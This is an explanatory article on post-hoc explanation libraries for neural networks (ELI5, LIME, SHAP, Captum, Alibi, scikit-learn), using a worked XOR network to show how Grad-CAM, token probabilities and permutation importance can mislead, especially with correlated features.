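# Post-hoc explanation libraries for neural networks: what they reveal and where they mislead

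## Why a neural network needs a separate explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Neural networks are its usual subject because people can seldom work out from the numbers inside a network why it gave a particular output. Programmers mostly get such explanations from free Python libraries, and ELI5, LIME and SHAP are among the best known. These libraries take a trained model and some data and return numbers meant to show which features the model relied on. A feature is one input to the model, such as a column of a table, a word or a pixel.

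A model that scores well on test data may still need an explanation. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for an interpretation when the score leaves out something that matters in use. One of Lipton's examples is a model described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, which predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients received more aggressive treatment and died less often, so a test set from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. The error lies in how the model uses the asthma column, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

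### How a multilayer perceptron computes its output

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest kind of neural network. It is built from units, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes as small calculations in two steps. A unit first multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products and a constant, the bias, to get a sum z. It then passes z through a fixed non-linear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

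Units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the final output are the hidden layers. With one hidden layer and a single output, the whole computation is

h = ReLU(Wx + c), then y = w·h + b

where x is the list of features, W and c hold the hidden units' weights and biases, h is the list of hidden values, and w and b are the weights and bias of the output. Training adjusts all of these numbers until the outputs come close to the right answers for the training examples. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, points out that the examples fix only what the last layer must produce. Nothing in them settles what a hidden unit should stand for.

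The chapter's own first example is small enough to follow by hand, and it is the network that every method in the following pages will have to explain. It has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two hidden units:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

| x1 | x2 | First hidden unit, ReLU(x1 + x2) | Second hidden unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
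| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, a function called "exclusive or", or XOR. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on. The second gives the amount by which that count exceeds one, or 0 if it doesn't. The output layer subtracts twice the second unit's value from the first's, so the output is 0 when both inputs are on.

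All of this depends on the ReLU. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that the extra layer adds nothing without a non-linear function, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Without its two ReLUs, the example becomes (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2. This formula is easy to read, because each input that is on lowers the output by one, but it gives 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are off.

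### Why its weights do not read like a linear model's

That last formula is a linear model, with one weight per feature plus a constant. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, shows the usual way to read such a model. Its example fits a linear model to a 1985 survey of 534 American workers and gives education a weight of about 0.055. The weight is the change in the model's output for one more year of education with every other feature held fixed. The documentation quotes it in dollars per hour, but the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so one more year of education multiplies the predicted wage by about 1.13. This reading holds for every worker in the data, whatever their other features are.

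Linear weights can also mislead. Age and experience rise together in the survey, and when scikit-learn's developers refitted the model on different parts of the data, the weight for one was positive whenever the weight for the other was negative. Lipton adds that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can change sign depending on whether the model also has features for old age or weak immunity, and that a linear model with enough features may be harder to understand than a compact network. Still, each weight has a definite meaning within its model, which is how much the output changes when that feature alone increases by one.

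Weights have that meaning only in a rigid kind of model, where increasing a feature always moves the output in the direction given by the sign of its weight. *Multilayer Perceptrons* gives body temperature as a counterexample, since a rise signals more health risk above 37°C and less below it. A modeller can fix this by using the distance from 37°C as the feature. There is no obvious equivalent for photographs of cats and dogs, because what a bright pixel means depends on the pixels around it.

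XOR is the smallest example of the same problem. A linear model that gets the first three rows of the table right must have a constant of 0 and two weights of 1, so it outputs 2 on the fourth row, where the right answer is 0. Jurafsky and Martin credit Minsky and Papert with proving in 1969 that no single perceptron could compute the function. The linear model with the lowest average squared error over the four rows gives both inputs a weight of 0 and always outputs 0.5. It misses every answer by 0.5, and anyone reading its weights would conclude that the inputs are irrelevant.

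The example network, which contains nine numbers, cannot be read in the same way. Each of the four weights attached to an input is +1, which in a linear model would mean that both inputs raise the output. In the network, switching x2 on raises the output from 0 to 1 if x1 is off but lowers it from 1 to 0 if x1 is on. The later weight of −2 does not belong to either input. The rule "exactly one" comes from the combination of the nine numbers, not from any single weight.

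Averaged over the four rows, neither input has any effect on the output. Turning x2 on raises the output in one half of the table and lowers it by the same amount in the other. Knowing only the value of x2 therefore doesn't help predict the output, because the two rows with x2 on have outputs of 1 and 0, and so do the two rows with x2 off. The same is true of x1. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and in this table the inputs affect the output only through their interaction.

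Another obstacle is that quite different weights can produce the same behaviour. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that training could reach other, equally good solutions to XOR, depending on its starting point, and would usually not reach one with such clean whole numbers. One alternative, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), reproduces the output column exactly, but each input now has a weight of +1 into one hidden unit and −1 into the other. Even the size of a weight means little alone, because multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the network's output unchanged.

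The two solutions give different outputs for some inputs outside the four rows. When both inputs are 0.5, the example network outputs 1 and the alternative outputs 0. Two networks that do the same job perfectly may therefore need different explanations, so an explanation has to be specific to a particular trained network.

Real networks are also hard to understand because of their size. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* trains a deliberately small MLP to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as inputs and 40 hidden units. It classifies about 95% of the test digits correctly, and its first layer alone has 31,360 weights. Plotting these weights as images can give hints about how training went. Patches without structure may be weights that the network never used, and very large values may mean that the training settings were poorly chosen. The plots don't explain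 why the network classified a given image as a 7. In larger networks, one prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no person can follow from input to output, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025).

Researchers study networks from the inside, but they disagree about how far this can go. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic spent years trying to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Cammarata is far more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the research company Goodfire, and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons (units) in models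 with up to trillions of parameters. Even if that is right, a separate explanation is still needed, as the example network shows. Both of its hidden units are perfectly clear, one a count and the other an excess, yet a person who understands them still has no figure for how much x1 matters.

### What the separate explanation consists of

Lipton separates two things that people want from an interpretable model. One is transparency, an understanding of how the model works. The other is whatever else the model can tell them, and this is where post-hoc explanations come in. They may be useful without showing the mechanism at all, much as a person can give reasons for a decision without knowing what their neurons did. (The alternative is to train a model simple enough to read in the first place, a choice that comes up near the end.)

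The libraries mostly produce feature attributions. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations* (2024) defines an attribution for an input with m features, x = (x1, …, xm), as a list of m numbers, a = (a1, …, am), each giving the importance of the matching feature to the prediction. For the example network, the list has two numbers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a long survey of the field, calls such scores an indirect way to explain a model, which seems fair, since they replace the computation with a summary.

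Some explanation methods need access to the model's internals. Those that use gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes) work on neural networks but not on, say, a set of hand-written rules. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's outputs for inputs that the method chooses. *Methods Overview* describes four steps: sample the data, alter the sample, collect the model's predictions for the altered data, and combine them into a result. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) gives the example of LIME, which can explain any class of black-box model.

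A model-agnostic method does not use a model's weights, so its user can switch models and keep the same kind of explanation. However, a few outputs may fit more than one account of how the model produced them. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) warns that nobody can guarantee that a model-agnostic explanation reflects how the model reaches its decisions.

An explanation can also be global, describing a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, or local, concerning a single prediction. ELI5's *Overview* describes a library organised around this division, with one function that shows what a model does in general and another that explains one prediction.

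How much a reader can rely on an explanation depends on its fidelity and stability. Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the model does. Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone recomputes it or makes a small change to the input, the method's settings or the training run.

### Three questions an explanation may have to answer

"Explain this network" can mean at least three things, and each has a different kind of answer for the example network.

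Someone may want to know which inputs the network uses overall. A hospital might ask this before it stops paying for an expensive measurement, and an auditor might ask it to make sure the network doesn't use a forbidden column. In the example, the table shows that the network uses both inputs, since nobody could work out the output from either one alone.

The explanation for a single prediction depends on what the prediction is compared with. Suppose x1 is on, x2 is off and the output is 1. Compared with the row where both inputs are off, which outputs 0, the output is 1 because x1 is on. If the comparison is instead with the row where both are on, which also outputs 0, the output is 1 because x2 is off. The row where only x2 is on outputs 1 as well, so that comparison leaves no difference to explain. Nothing in the network makes one of these comparisons the right one. A method that attributes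 a single prediction to its inputs has to use one comparison or a mixture of them, and a user who accepts the default settings may never learn which.

A person refused a bank loan is more likely to ask what would change the prediction. A counterfactual explanation identifies the features that would have to be different for the model to give the desired output. In the row just discussed, switching either input is enough to turn the 1 into a 0. This explanation doesn't require dividing credit between the inputs, and anyone can check it by running the network on the changed input. *Methods Overview* suggests that LIME and SHAP may be less suitable than counterfactuals for justifying high-stakes decisions to others, because their attributions are themselves a kind of model on top of the one under study, whereas counterfactuals report that model's raw predictions.

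Readers can easily confuse these questions, especially by taking what drove a prediction as what would change it. In the row where both inputs are on, the output is 0. Switching off either x1 or x2 alone changes the output to 1, but switching off both leaves it at 0. If a reader treats an attribution as a list of separate effects to add together, no two numbers can give all three results.

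## Choosing a question and a library

ELI5's functions for the first two of these questions, `show_weights` and `show_prediction`, are thin wrappers that pass the model to code ELI5's developers wrote for its type. They therefore work only with model types that have such code.

Few of the models that ELI5 can explain directly are neural networks. Its documentation page for scikit-learn models covers linear models, linear support vector machines (which also compute a weighted sum), decision trees and ensembles of trees. For a linear model, ELI5 prints each feature's name next to its weight. For a tree, it follows an example's path from the root to a leaf and credits each change in score to the feature used at that split. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has neither a single weight per feature nor a path to follow, and the page does not list scikit-learn's two MLP classes, `MLPClassifier` and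 `MLPRegressor`.

That leaves three methods. ELI5's *Inspecting Black-Box Estimators* describes two for models that the library cannot read. One is permutation importance, which measures how much a model's score drops when one feature's values are shuffled among the examples. The other is LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input. ELI5's version of LIME for text, TextExplainer, works with any function that returns class probabilities, including an MLP that classifies text. Support for other kinds of data is experimental, and ELI5's *LIME* warns that users may need to write their own code to generate suitable examples for each dataset. The third method, Grad-CAM, applies only to image classifiers.

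ELI5 prints the results of these methods in similar tables, although the numbers mean different things. In ELI5's *TextExplainer* tutorial, the default explanation of a post about kidney stones gives the words a total contribution of +5.929 and the constant −0.103. They add up to a score of 5.826, which corresponds to a probability of 0.996 that the post is about medicine. The score is in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of a class's probability to the probability of its absence), so 5.929 is not a change in probability. When the tutorial uses a small decision tree as the simple model instead, the "Weight" column shows 0.5461 for "kidney" and 0.4539 for "pain". These are shares of the tree's total importance, which add up to 1 and have no sign, so a reader cannot tell from them whether a word makes the medical class more or less likely.

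### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) highlights the parts of an image that raised the score of a chosen class. It works on convolutional networks, which are image models whose hidden layers preserve spatial position. Each of these layers contains a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each map shows how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.

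The method takes the gradient of the class score s with respect to every cell of every map in one layer. The average gradient over a map becomes that map's weight, and a weighted sum of the maps gives the heatmap H:

α_k = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂s/∂A_k(i, j)

H(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Here A_k is the k-th map. Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −1. A cell with values of 4 and 1 in the two maps gets 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. A cell with values of 1 and 2 gets −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. ELI5 then scales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and stretches it over the image.

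ELI5's *Explaining Keras image classifier predictions with Grad-CAM* applies the method to a photograph of a dog and a cat. The network, MobileNetV2, gives the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.81. Its last convolutional layers produce 7 by 7 maps from an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell of the heatmap covers 32 by 32 pixels. Nine neighbouring cells over the dog have values between 0.77 and 1, and the bottom three rows are close to 0. The smooth edges in the finished picture come from resizing the grid, and the tutorial calls the result "only a rough approximation".

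ELI5's *Keras* describes a low heatmap value as a smaller effect on the class score, but the ReLU also sets to 0 any region that lowers the score. The scaling also hides the strength of the evidence, so a bright patch does not mean that the network gave the class a high probability. In the tutorial, the heatmap for "tiger cat" clearly highlights the cat, although the class had a probability of only about 0.005, and even "mud turtle" produces a noisy heatmap.

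The heatmap also depends on settings. In the tutorial, each of three layers gives a different heatmap. By default, ELI5 takes the gradient of the model's output, which is usually a probability. The paper that introduced Grad-CAM instead recommends the raw score before softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to 1. With probabilities, a region can count in favour of one class merely by lowering the score of another. In the dog example, removing the softmax made the heatmap slightly brighter.

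None of this helps with an ordinary MLP, even one that classifies images. Its hidden units have no spatial positions, so they don't form a grid that can be laid over the image.

### Why token probabilities are not explanations

ELI5's newer display for OpenAI models is easy to mistake for a fourth method. Before a large language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every possible next token a probability. The display, described in ELI5's *OpenAI*, colours likely tokens green and unlikely ones red.

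ELI5's *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions* gives GPT-4o a description of a table lamp and asks for the lamp's material, colour, price and other details, although the description gives no price. The display shows high confidence in "metal" and much lower confidence in the price, 150.00. The low confidence is a useful warning that the price is a guess, but the display does not show which words in the description made the model output 150 rather than, say, 90.

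The display could not do so because it does not use the description. ELI5's source code colours the tokens according to the log probabilities that OpenAI returns, and does not use the argument meant for the input document. A feature attribution connects an output to the inputs, but a token's probability is part of the output. The equivalent for the XOR network would be to print the output 1 in green. Finding out which words mattered requires changing them and rerunning the model.

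The probabilities can mislead even as a measure of confidence. When the prompt asks for an analysis of the likely price first, the model gives a range of $150 to $300 and picks $225. The display then shows very high confidence in the final 225.00, because the model only has to repeat a number it has already written. A second run of the same prompt, with more randomness in token sampling, ended at $250. Most of the uncertainty about the price was in the analysis, so someone who checks only the final answer would miss it.

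### ELI5's releases and a conflict over TensorFlow

ELI5 appeared as a pre-release in September 2016, and version 0.1 followed in November. It added LIME within the first week, permutation importance in August 2017 and Grad-CAM in August 2019. After two releases on the same day in May 2022, the next was version 0.14.0 in March 2025, which added support for recent versions of Python and scikit-learn. Version 0.15.0 added the token display in April 2025. The changelog dates the latest release, 0.16.0, to 20 April 2024, presumably a mistake for 2025, since that date is a year before 0.15.0.

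ELI5's documentation contradicts itself about which versions of TensorFlow, the software underneath many Keras models, work with Grad-CAM. The overview for version 0.16.0 says that Grad-CAM works only with TensorFlow 1.x and needs ELI5 0.13 or earlier. According to ELI5's *Changelog*, version 0.16.0 supports TensorFlow 2.x and Keras 3.x, and only users of TensorFlow 1.x need a version before 0.14. The changelog is probably right and the note in the overview outdated, because the developers tested the Grad-CAM tutorial with TensorFlow 2.19.0 and Keras 3.9.2.

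### How the other libraries compare

Someone who works only with neural networks has little reason to start with ELI5, since other libraries offer the same methods and more. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values from game theory. The LIME package comes from the researchers who invented the LIME method. Captum is for models built with PyTorch, a neural network framework. Alibi, from the company Seldon, collects many kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. The inspection module is part of scikit-learn, so it has no separate release.

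| Library | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP 0.54.1 (October 2026) | Why does this prediction differ from the average one? | Any prediction function for KernelExplainer; the network itself for DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer | KernelExplainer is the slowest of the three and DeepExplainer the fastest | Signed amounts that add up to the output minus the average output over the background data |
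| LIME 0.2.0.1 (June 2020) | Which features matter for predictions close to this one? | A function that returns class probabilities | Usually thousands of model outputs per explanation | Weights of a simple model fitted to the probability |
| Captum 0.9.0 (April 2026) | Which features or hidden units account for this output, compared with a baseline input? | A PyTorch model, with gradients for most methods | Often tens of gradient calculations per explanation | For integrated gradients, signed amounts that add up to the output minus the baseline's output |
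| Seldon's Alibi 0.9.6 (April 2024) | What would change this prediction? (Other methods cover the other two questions.) | A prediction function for many methods; a TensorFlow or Keras model for some | Varies widely by method | A counterfactual is a changed input, not a score |
| scikit-learn's inspection module | Which features does the model rely on overall? | A fitted model with scikit-learn's interface, and labelled data for permutation importance | One pass over the data for each feature and each shuffle | The drop in the model's score |

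The totals for SHAP and Captum depend on what the model's output is compared with. In the row of the XOR table where only x1 is on, the output is 1. If all four rows serve as background data (the examples whose values stand in for features treated as absent), the average output is 0.5, so SHAP's two values must add up to the difference, 0.5. If the baseline has both inputs off, its output is 0, so Captum's integrated gradients must add up to 1. Both totals are correct, but they answer different questions, so a user can't compare the two results directly.

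An attribution of zero can also mislead. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* says that it means the feature made no contribution. In its own example, a small network with three inputs, the first input of the second test case has an attribution of exactly 0. But the weights show that this input affects the output through two hidden units whose effects cancel out. Raising the input to 1 switches one of those units off, and the output moves from about −4.42 to −4.69. The network does use the input, and the zero holds only for the comparison with the baseline.

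Permutation importance has a similar trap in Alibi, which can report it as a ratio or a difference. In Seldon's *PermutationImportance*, a feature that the model ignores scores about 1 as a ratio and about 0 as a difference. The ratio helps when comparing different problems, but a ratio of errors is undefined for the XOR network, whose original error is 0. Alibi's exact calculation pairs every example with every other one, which creates 999,000 altered rows per feature for 1,000 examples. Alibi also offers a faster estimate.

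The age of a release matters mainly for practical reasons. The package listing piwheels' *lime* shows no release of LIME since June 2020, so users may have to resolve conflicts with newer software themselves. piwheels' *captum* shows a new version of Captum in most years since 2019. According to Alibi's *v0.9.6* (2024), Alibi moved in January 2024 from the permissive Apache licence to the Business Source License, which does not allow production use by default. A company should check the licence terms before building on Alibi.

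SHAP changes often, so older code can misread its results. According to its *Release notes*, SHAP has returned the values for models with several outputs as one array instead of a list since version 0.45.0, in March 2024. As a result, `shap_values[0]`, which used to hold the values for the first class, now holds those for the first example. SHAP's package page still has a snippet that uses the old order, so it is worth checking the shape of the result before plotting.

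### Matching the tool to the question

A workable rule is to write the question as a comparison, pick a method whose output answers it, and only then choose between libraries based on access and speed.

Permutation importance shows whether the network would do worse without the information in one column by measuring the drop in score. scikit-learn's version is the simplest choice for an MLP trained in scikit-learn. The same module also draws partial dependence plots, which instead show how the average prediction changes with one feature. Both plots would be flat for the XOR network because neither input has an effect on average.

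For a single prediction, SHAP suits a comparison with typical examples, and Captum suits a comparison with one chosen baseline if the model is in PyTorch. If the network is available only through a web service that returns just probabilities, methods that need gradients won't work, which leaves SHAP's KernelExplainer or LIME. LIME is better for questions about small changes around one input than for comparisons with a baseline. For an image classifier, Grad-CAM is enough if the user only needs to know roughly which parts of the image support the prediction, and Captum includes a version for PyTorch.

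If someone wants to know what would change the outcome, Alibi can search for a counterfactual, and one of its methods needs only the model's predictions. No library is necessary when there are few inputs, as with the XOR network, where a person can try all four rows.

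## Ranking a network's inputs by permutation importance

Permutation importance, the drop in a network's score when one input column is shuffled, is the usual way to find out which inputs the network relies on overall. The column can't simply be deleted, because a trained network needs a value for every input. ELI5's *Permutation Importance* describes keeping the column and replacing its values with noise. The noise should have the same distribution as the real values, because the network might otherwise fail for reasons unrelated to the column's importance. Shuffling is the simplest way to get such noise, since giving each example another example's value preserves the column's distribution but breaks its link to the right answers.

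### The procedure and its settings

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* sets out the steps. First compute the network's score s on a dataset. Then shuffle column j, leave the other columns alone, and compute the score again. After K shuffles, the importance of feature j is the original score minus the average score after shuffling:

I_j = s − (1/K) Σ_k s_{j,k}

If the user measures an error instead of a score, the importance is the rise in the error. In ELI5, the whole calculation for a scikit-learn network takes one line:

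```
perm = PermutationImportance(mlp, n_iter=30).fit(X_test, y_test)
```

By default, the wrapper's `fit` method shuffles the inputs without retraining the network. It stores the average score drops in `feature_importances_` and their standard deviations in `feature_importances_std_`. For a network built in other software, ELI5 provides `get_score_importances`, which needs only the data and a function that returns a score.

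The choice of score can change which features appear important. In scikit-learn's guide, a linear model of diabetes progression has an R² (the share of the variation it explains) of 0.356. Shuffling a blood measurement called s5 lowers R² by 0.204, and shuffling body mass index lowers it by 0.176. For four features, the average drop is more than two standard deviations above zero. When the score is the average percentage error instead, only three features meet that threshold, and sex is no longer among them. The choice matters most when one class is rare. A network can miss most cases of a rare disease and still have high accuracy, so shuffling the column that identifies the disease may hardly change the accuracy.

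The wrapper shuffles each column five times by default, while scikit-learn's examples use 30 shuffles. With an already trained network, the standard deviation reflects only random variation between shuffles. It doesn't measure how much the importances would change with different test data or if the network were retrained.

The user also has to choose whether to compute importances on training data or on held-out data, which the network did not see in training. According to the notes in ELI5's source code, importances from training data do not show which features help the network with new examples. A network may have memorised accidental patterns in a column, and shuffling that column would then lower its score on the training data but not on held-out data. scikit-learn's guide suggests that such a column may be causing the network to overfit.

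ELI5 can also train new copies of the network on different parts of the data and average their importances. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) calls this learner importance, because it shows how much networks trained this way tend to rely on a feature, rather than how much any particular network does. Someone explaining a network already in use needs model importance, which describes that one fixed network.

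### The XOR network

Suppose the four input pairs of the example network are equally common. The network gets every answer right, so its accuracy is 1. On average, shuffling x1 leaves its value unchanged in half of the rows and flips it in the other half. Flipping x1 always flips the output of XOR, so the network gets those rows wrong. Accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5, so the importance of x1 is 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for x2.

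That figure is an average over shuffles. With only four rows of data, one shuffle in six leaves every value unchanged, giving an accuracy of 1, and another one in six flips all four values, giving 0. The average of five shuffles would differ from 0.5 by at least 0.1 about 69% of the time. With a few thousand rows, this variation is negligible.

Shuffling both columns also gives an accuracy of 0.5, because the output is then unrelated to the right answer. Accuracy therefore drops no further than when one column is shuffled, and the two importances add up to 1, twice the drop from shuffling both. Each input's importance includes the full drop from breaking the interaction, even though the interaction needs both inputs, so permutation importances are not shares of a total.

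Unlike partial dependence plots, which are flat for this network, permutation importance can detect inputs that matter only in combination, provided the model has learned the combination. The best linear model for the same data always outputs 0.5, so shuffling its inputs changes nothing and both importances are 0. scikit-learn's guide recommends checking the held-out score first, since a feature that looks unimportant in a bad model may be very important in a good one.

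### When two columns carry the same information

Correlated features can make permutation importance misleading even when the model is good. In scikit-learn's example, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) classifies breast tumours from strongly correlated measurements. Its permutation importances seem to show that no feature matters, because when one measurement is shuffled, the model can still get most of the same information from the others.

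ELI5's guide warns that dropping every feature below some importance threshold may remove a whole correlated group at once, however useful the group was. Removing features in steps, and retraining between steps, helps to some extent. scikit-learn's guide suggests grouping correlated features and keeping one from each group.

The XOR network shows that the error can go in either direction. If we add a third column, x3, that is a copy of x1, the network can use a mixture of the two in place of x1. The three networks below use different mixtures, but all give the right answer on every real row because x1 and x3 are equal there. The table shows how much shuffling one column raises the mean squared error.

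| What the network uses in place of x1 | Importance of x1 | Importance of its copy, x3 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The average of x1 and x3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 2x1 − x3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

In the second network, shuffling x1 makes it differ from its copy in half of the rows. In those rows, the average of the two is 0.5, so the network outputs 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. The mean squared error over all rows is therefore 0.125. Each copy looks a quarter as important as x2, although the information they share is just as necessary. In the third network, shuffling can make the mixture 2 or −1, values it never takes on real data. For example, when x1 and x2 are on and x3 is off, the network outputs −1. Errors like this make x1 look more important than x2.

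No test on real data could distinguish these three networks, because x1 and x3 always agree there. Their importances differ only because the networks give different outputs when x1 and x3 disagree. Shuffling x1 and x3 together, so that each row receives both values from a single other row, keeps them in agreement and gives the pair an importance of 0.5 in all three networks.

### Inputs the network never saw

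Shuffling one of two correlated columns forces a network to extrapolate, which means making predictions for inputs unlike any it was trained on. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Some shuffled rows are arithmetically impossible. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) deals with telescopes that record the flashes of light that gamma rays cause in the atmosphere. One of its features is the density of the flash's image, which is calculated from the image's brightness, width and length, which are also features. After a shuffle, the density no longer matches the brightness, width and length in the same row.

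To see how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated data for which they knew the correct ranking of the features. The target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 had a weight of 1, x6 had a weight of 0, and x7 to x10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of the rest, except that x1 and x2 could be correlated.

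We can calculate the correct ranking because, for a linear model with squared error, a feature's average importance is twice its squared weight times its variance, whatever its correlation with other features. A feature spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/12, so a weight of 1 gives an importance of about 0.167, and the first five features should therefore tie.

Hooker and Mentch trained a linear model, a random forest and a network with 20 hidden units on 2,000 observations. They measured permutation importance on the training data and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. With independent features, all three models ranked the inputs correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear model still ranked them correctly, but the network and the forest ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9 as well.

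Ranks can exaggerate small differences, since even a tiny upward error can break a tie. That can't be the whole explanation here, because x9's weight of 1.2 makes its true importance 44% higher than x1's. In a second simulation, where x1 and x2 had weights of only 0.8, more data reduced the error, but at high correlations some remained even with 5,000 observations.

Networks seem to go wrong differently from forests. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on 200 points each, with two correlated features, only the first of which affected the answer. The networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the data than near it. Shuffling a feature moves rows into regions without data, and if a network's output swings there, the swings count as importance.

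Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, found the same variability in the importances themselves. They trained 100 networks on separate samples of 200 observations, with two strongly correlated features that should have had nearly equal importance. The two importances averaged 0.47 and 0.51 across the networks (these are square roots of the rise in squared error), but were 0.20 and 0.93 in the most extreme network. The networks' scores in cross-validation (repeated testing on parts of the data left out of training) were all close to the best possible, so they did not indicate that the importances were unreliable.

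Zhu and Apley compared a neural network with two models made of decision trees, using 10,000 observations of four features, two of them correlated at 0.9. All three models predicted equally well within the data, but permutation importance ranked the features correctly only for the network.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated Hooker and Mentch's test and got a different result for the network. At a correlation of 0.9, the network's importances for x1 and x2 stayed close to their values for independent features, and only the forest's were inflated. The network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had learned the weighted sum almost perfectly. It probably also continued the straight-line pattern beyond the data.

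The two results are compatible if the inflation depends on how a particular network extrapolates. More data seems to help, but a good test score does not guarantee that the importances of correlated features are right.

### Restricted shuffling

One remedy is to shuffle a column only in ways that keep its relationship with the other columns. Borgonovo and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Convert every column to normal scores, by ranking its values and giving each one the value that a bell-curve variable would have at that rank.
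2. Predict the column's scores from those of the other columns. The residual is the difference between an example's actual score and its prediction.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the examples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Use the ranks to convert the new scores back to the column's original units.

A house in a high-tax district would thus keep the access to main roads that its tax rate predicts, and would swap only its deviation from that prediction with another house. The first and last steps keep the new values within the column's range. When Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled residuals without these steps, some of the new values were impossible.

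The new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores have a multivariate normal distribution. This condition fails if, for example, two columns have a U-shaped relationship.

Borgonovo and colleagues also compared free and restricted shuffling on the Boston Housing data, which has 13 features for each of 506 entries. Their network had two hidden layers of seven units. Both methods ranked access to main roads and the tax rate highest, but free shuffling gave road access about four times the importance that restricted shuffling did.

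The differences were much larger in a linear regression with terms for every pair of features. Freely shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220, while always guessing the average price would give an error of only about 84. With restricted shuffling, the increase was only 0.72. This regression extrapolated worst of the three models, even though it had the best test score on real houses, with an R² of about 0.92 against 0.85 for the network.

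The same regression gave absurd SHAP values. SHAP fills in absent features with values from background data, which can also create impossible combinations. For house 63, worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, yet the tax rate received a SHAP value of $448,000. Some of the predictions used to compute that value were around −$1 million. Borgonovo and colleagues reported much less trouble of this kind with the network.

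Restricted shuffling needs a second model to describe how the features depend on each other, and the result can depend heavily on that model. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that keep their correlations. For the zoning feature in the regression, knockoffs gave an importance of 54, 75 times the figure from shuffled residuals. Burk and colleagues' software offers four ways to generate the new values. The fastest assumes the features jointly follow a normal distribution and can't handle categorical features.

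### Unique information or reliance

Even with a perfect model, restricted shuffling gives correlated features less importance. For the ten-feature test, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the importance values that restricted shuffling should give for the true weighted sum. At a correlation of 0.9, the importance of x1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033, below that of x7, which has half the weight of x1. Extrapolation error doesn't cause this drop, because the true formula is correct everywhere.

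The 300% gap for road access in the housing network is therefore weak evidence of extrapolation error. In the ten-feature test, x1 is about five times as important under free shuffling as under restricted shuffling, even when the importance is computed on the true formula. Road access and the tax rate rise together in the housing data, so a gap of that size could arise even if the network extrapolated sensibly.

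Free shuffling measures how much the network's score depends on the values in a column, while restricted shuffling measures how much the column adds to the information in the other columns. In the three networks with a copy of x1, restricted shuffling always gives x1 and x3 an importance of 0 because each fully determines the other. The telescope's density feature would also get 0, even in a network that used no other feature.

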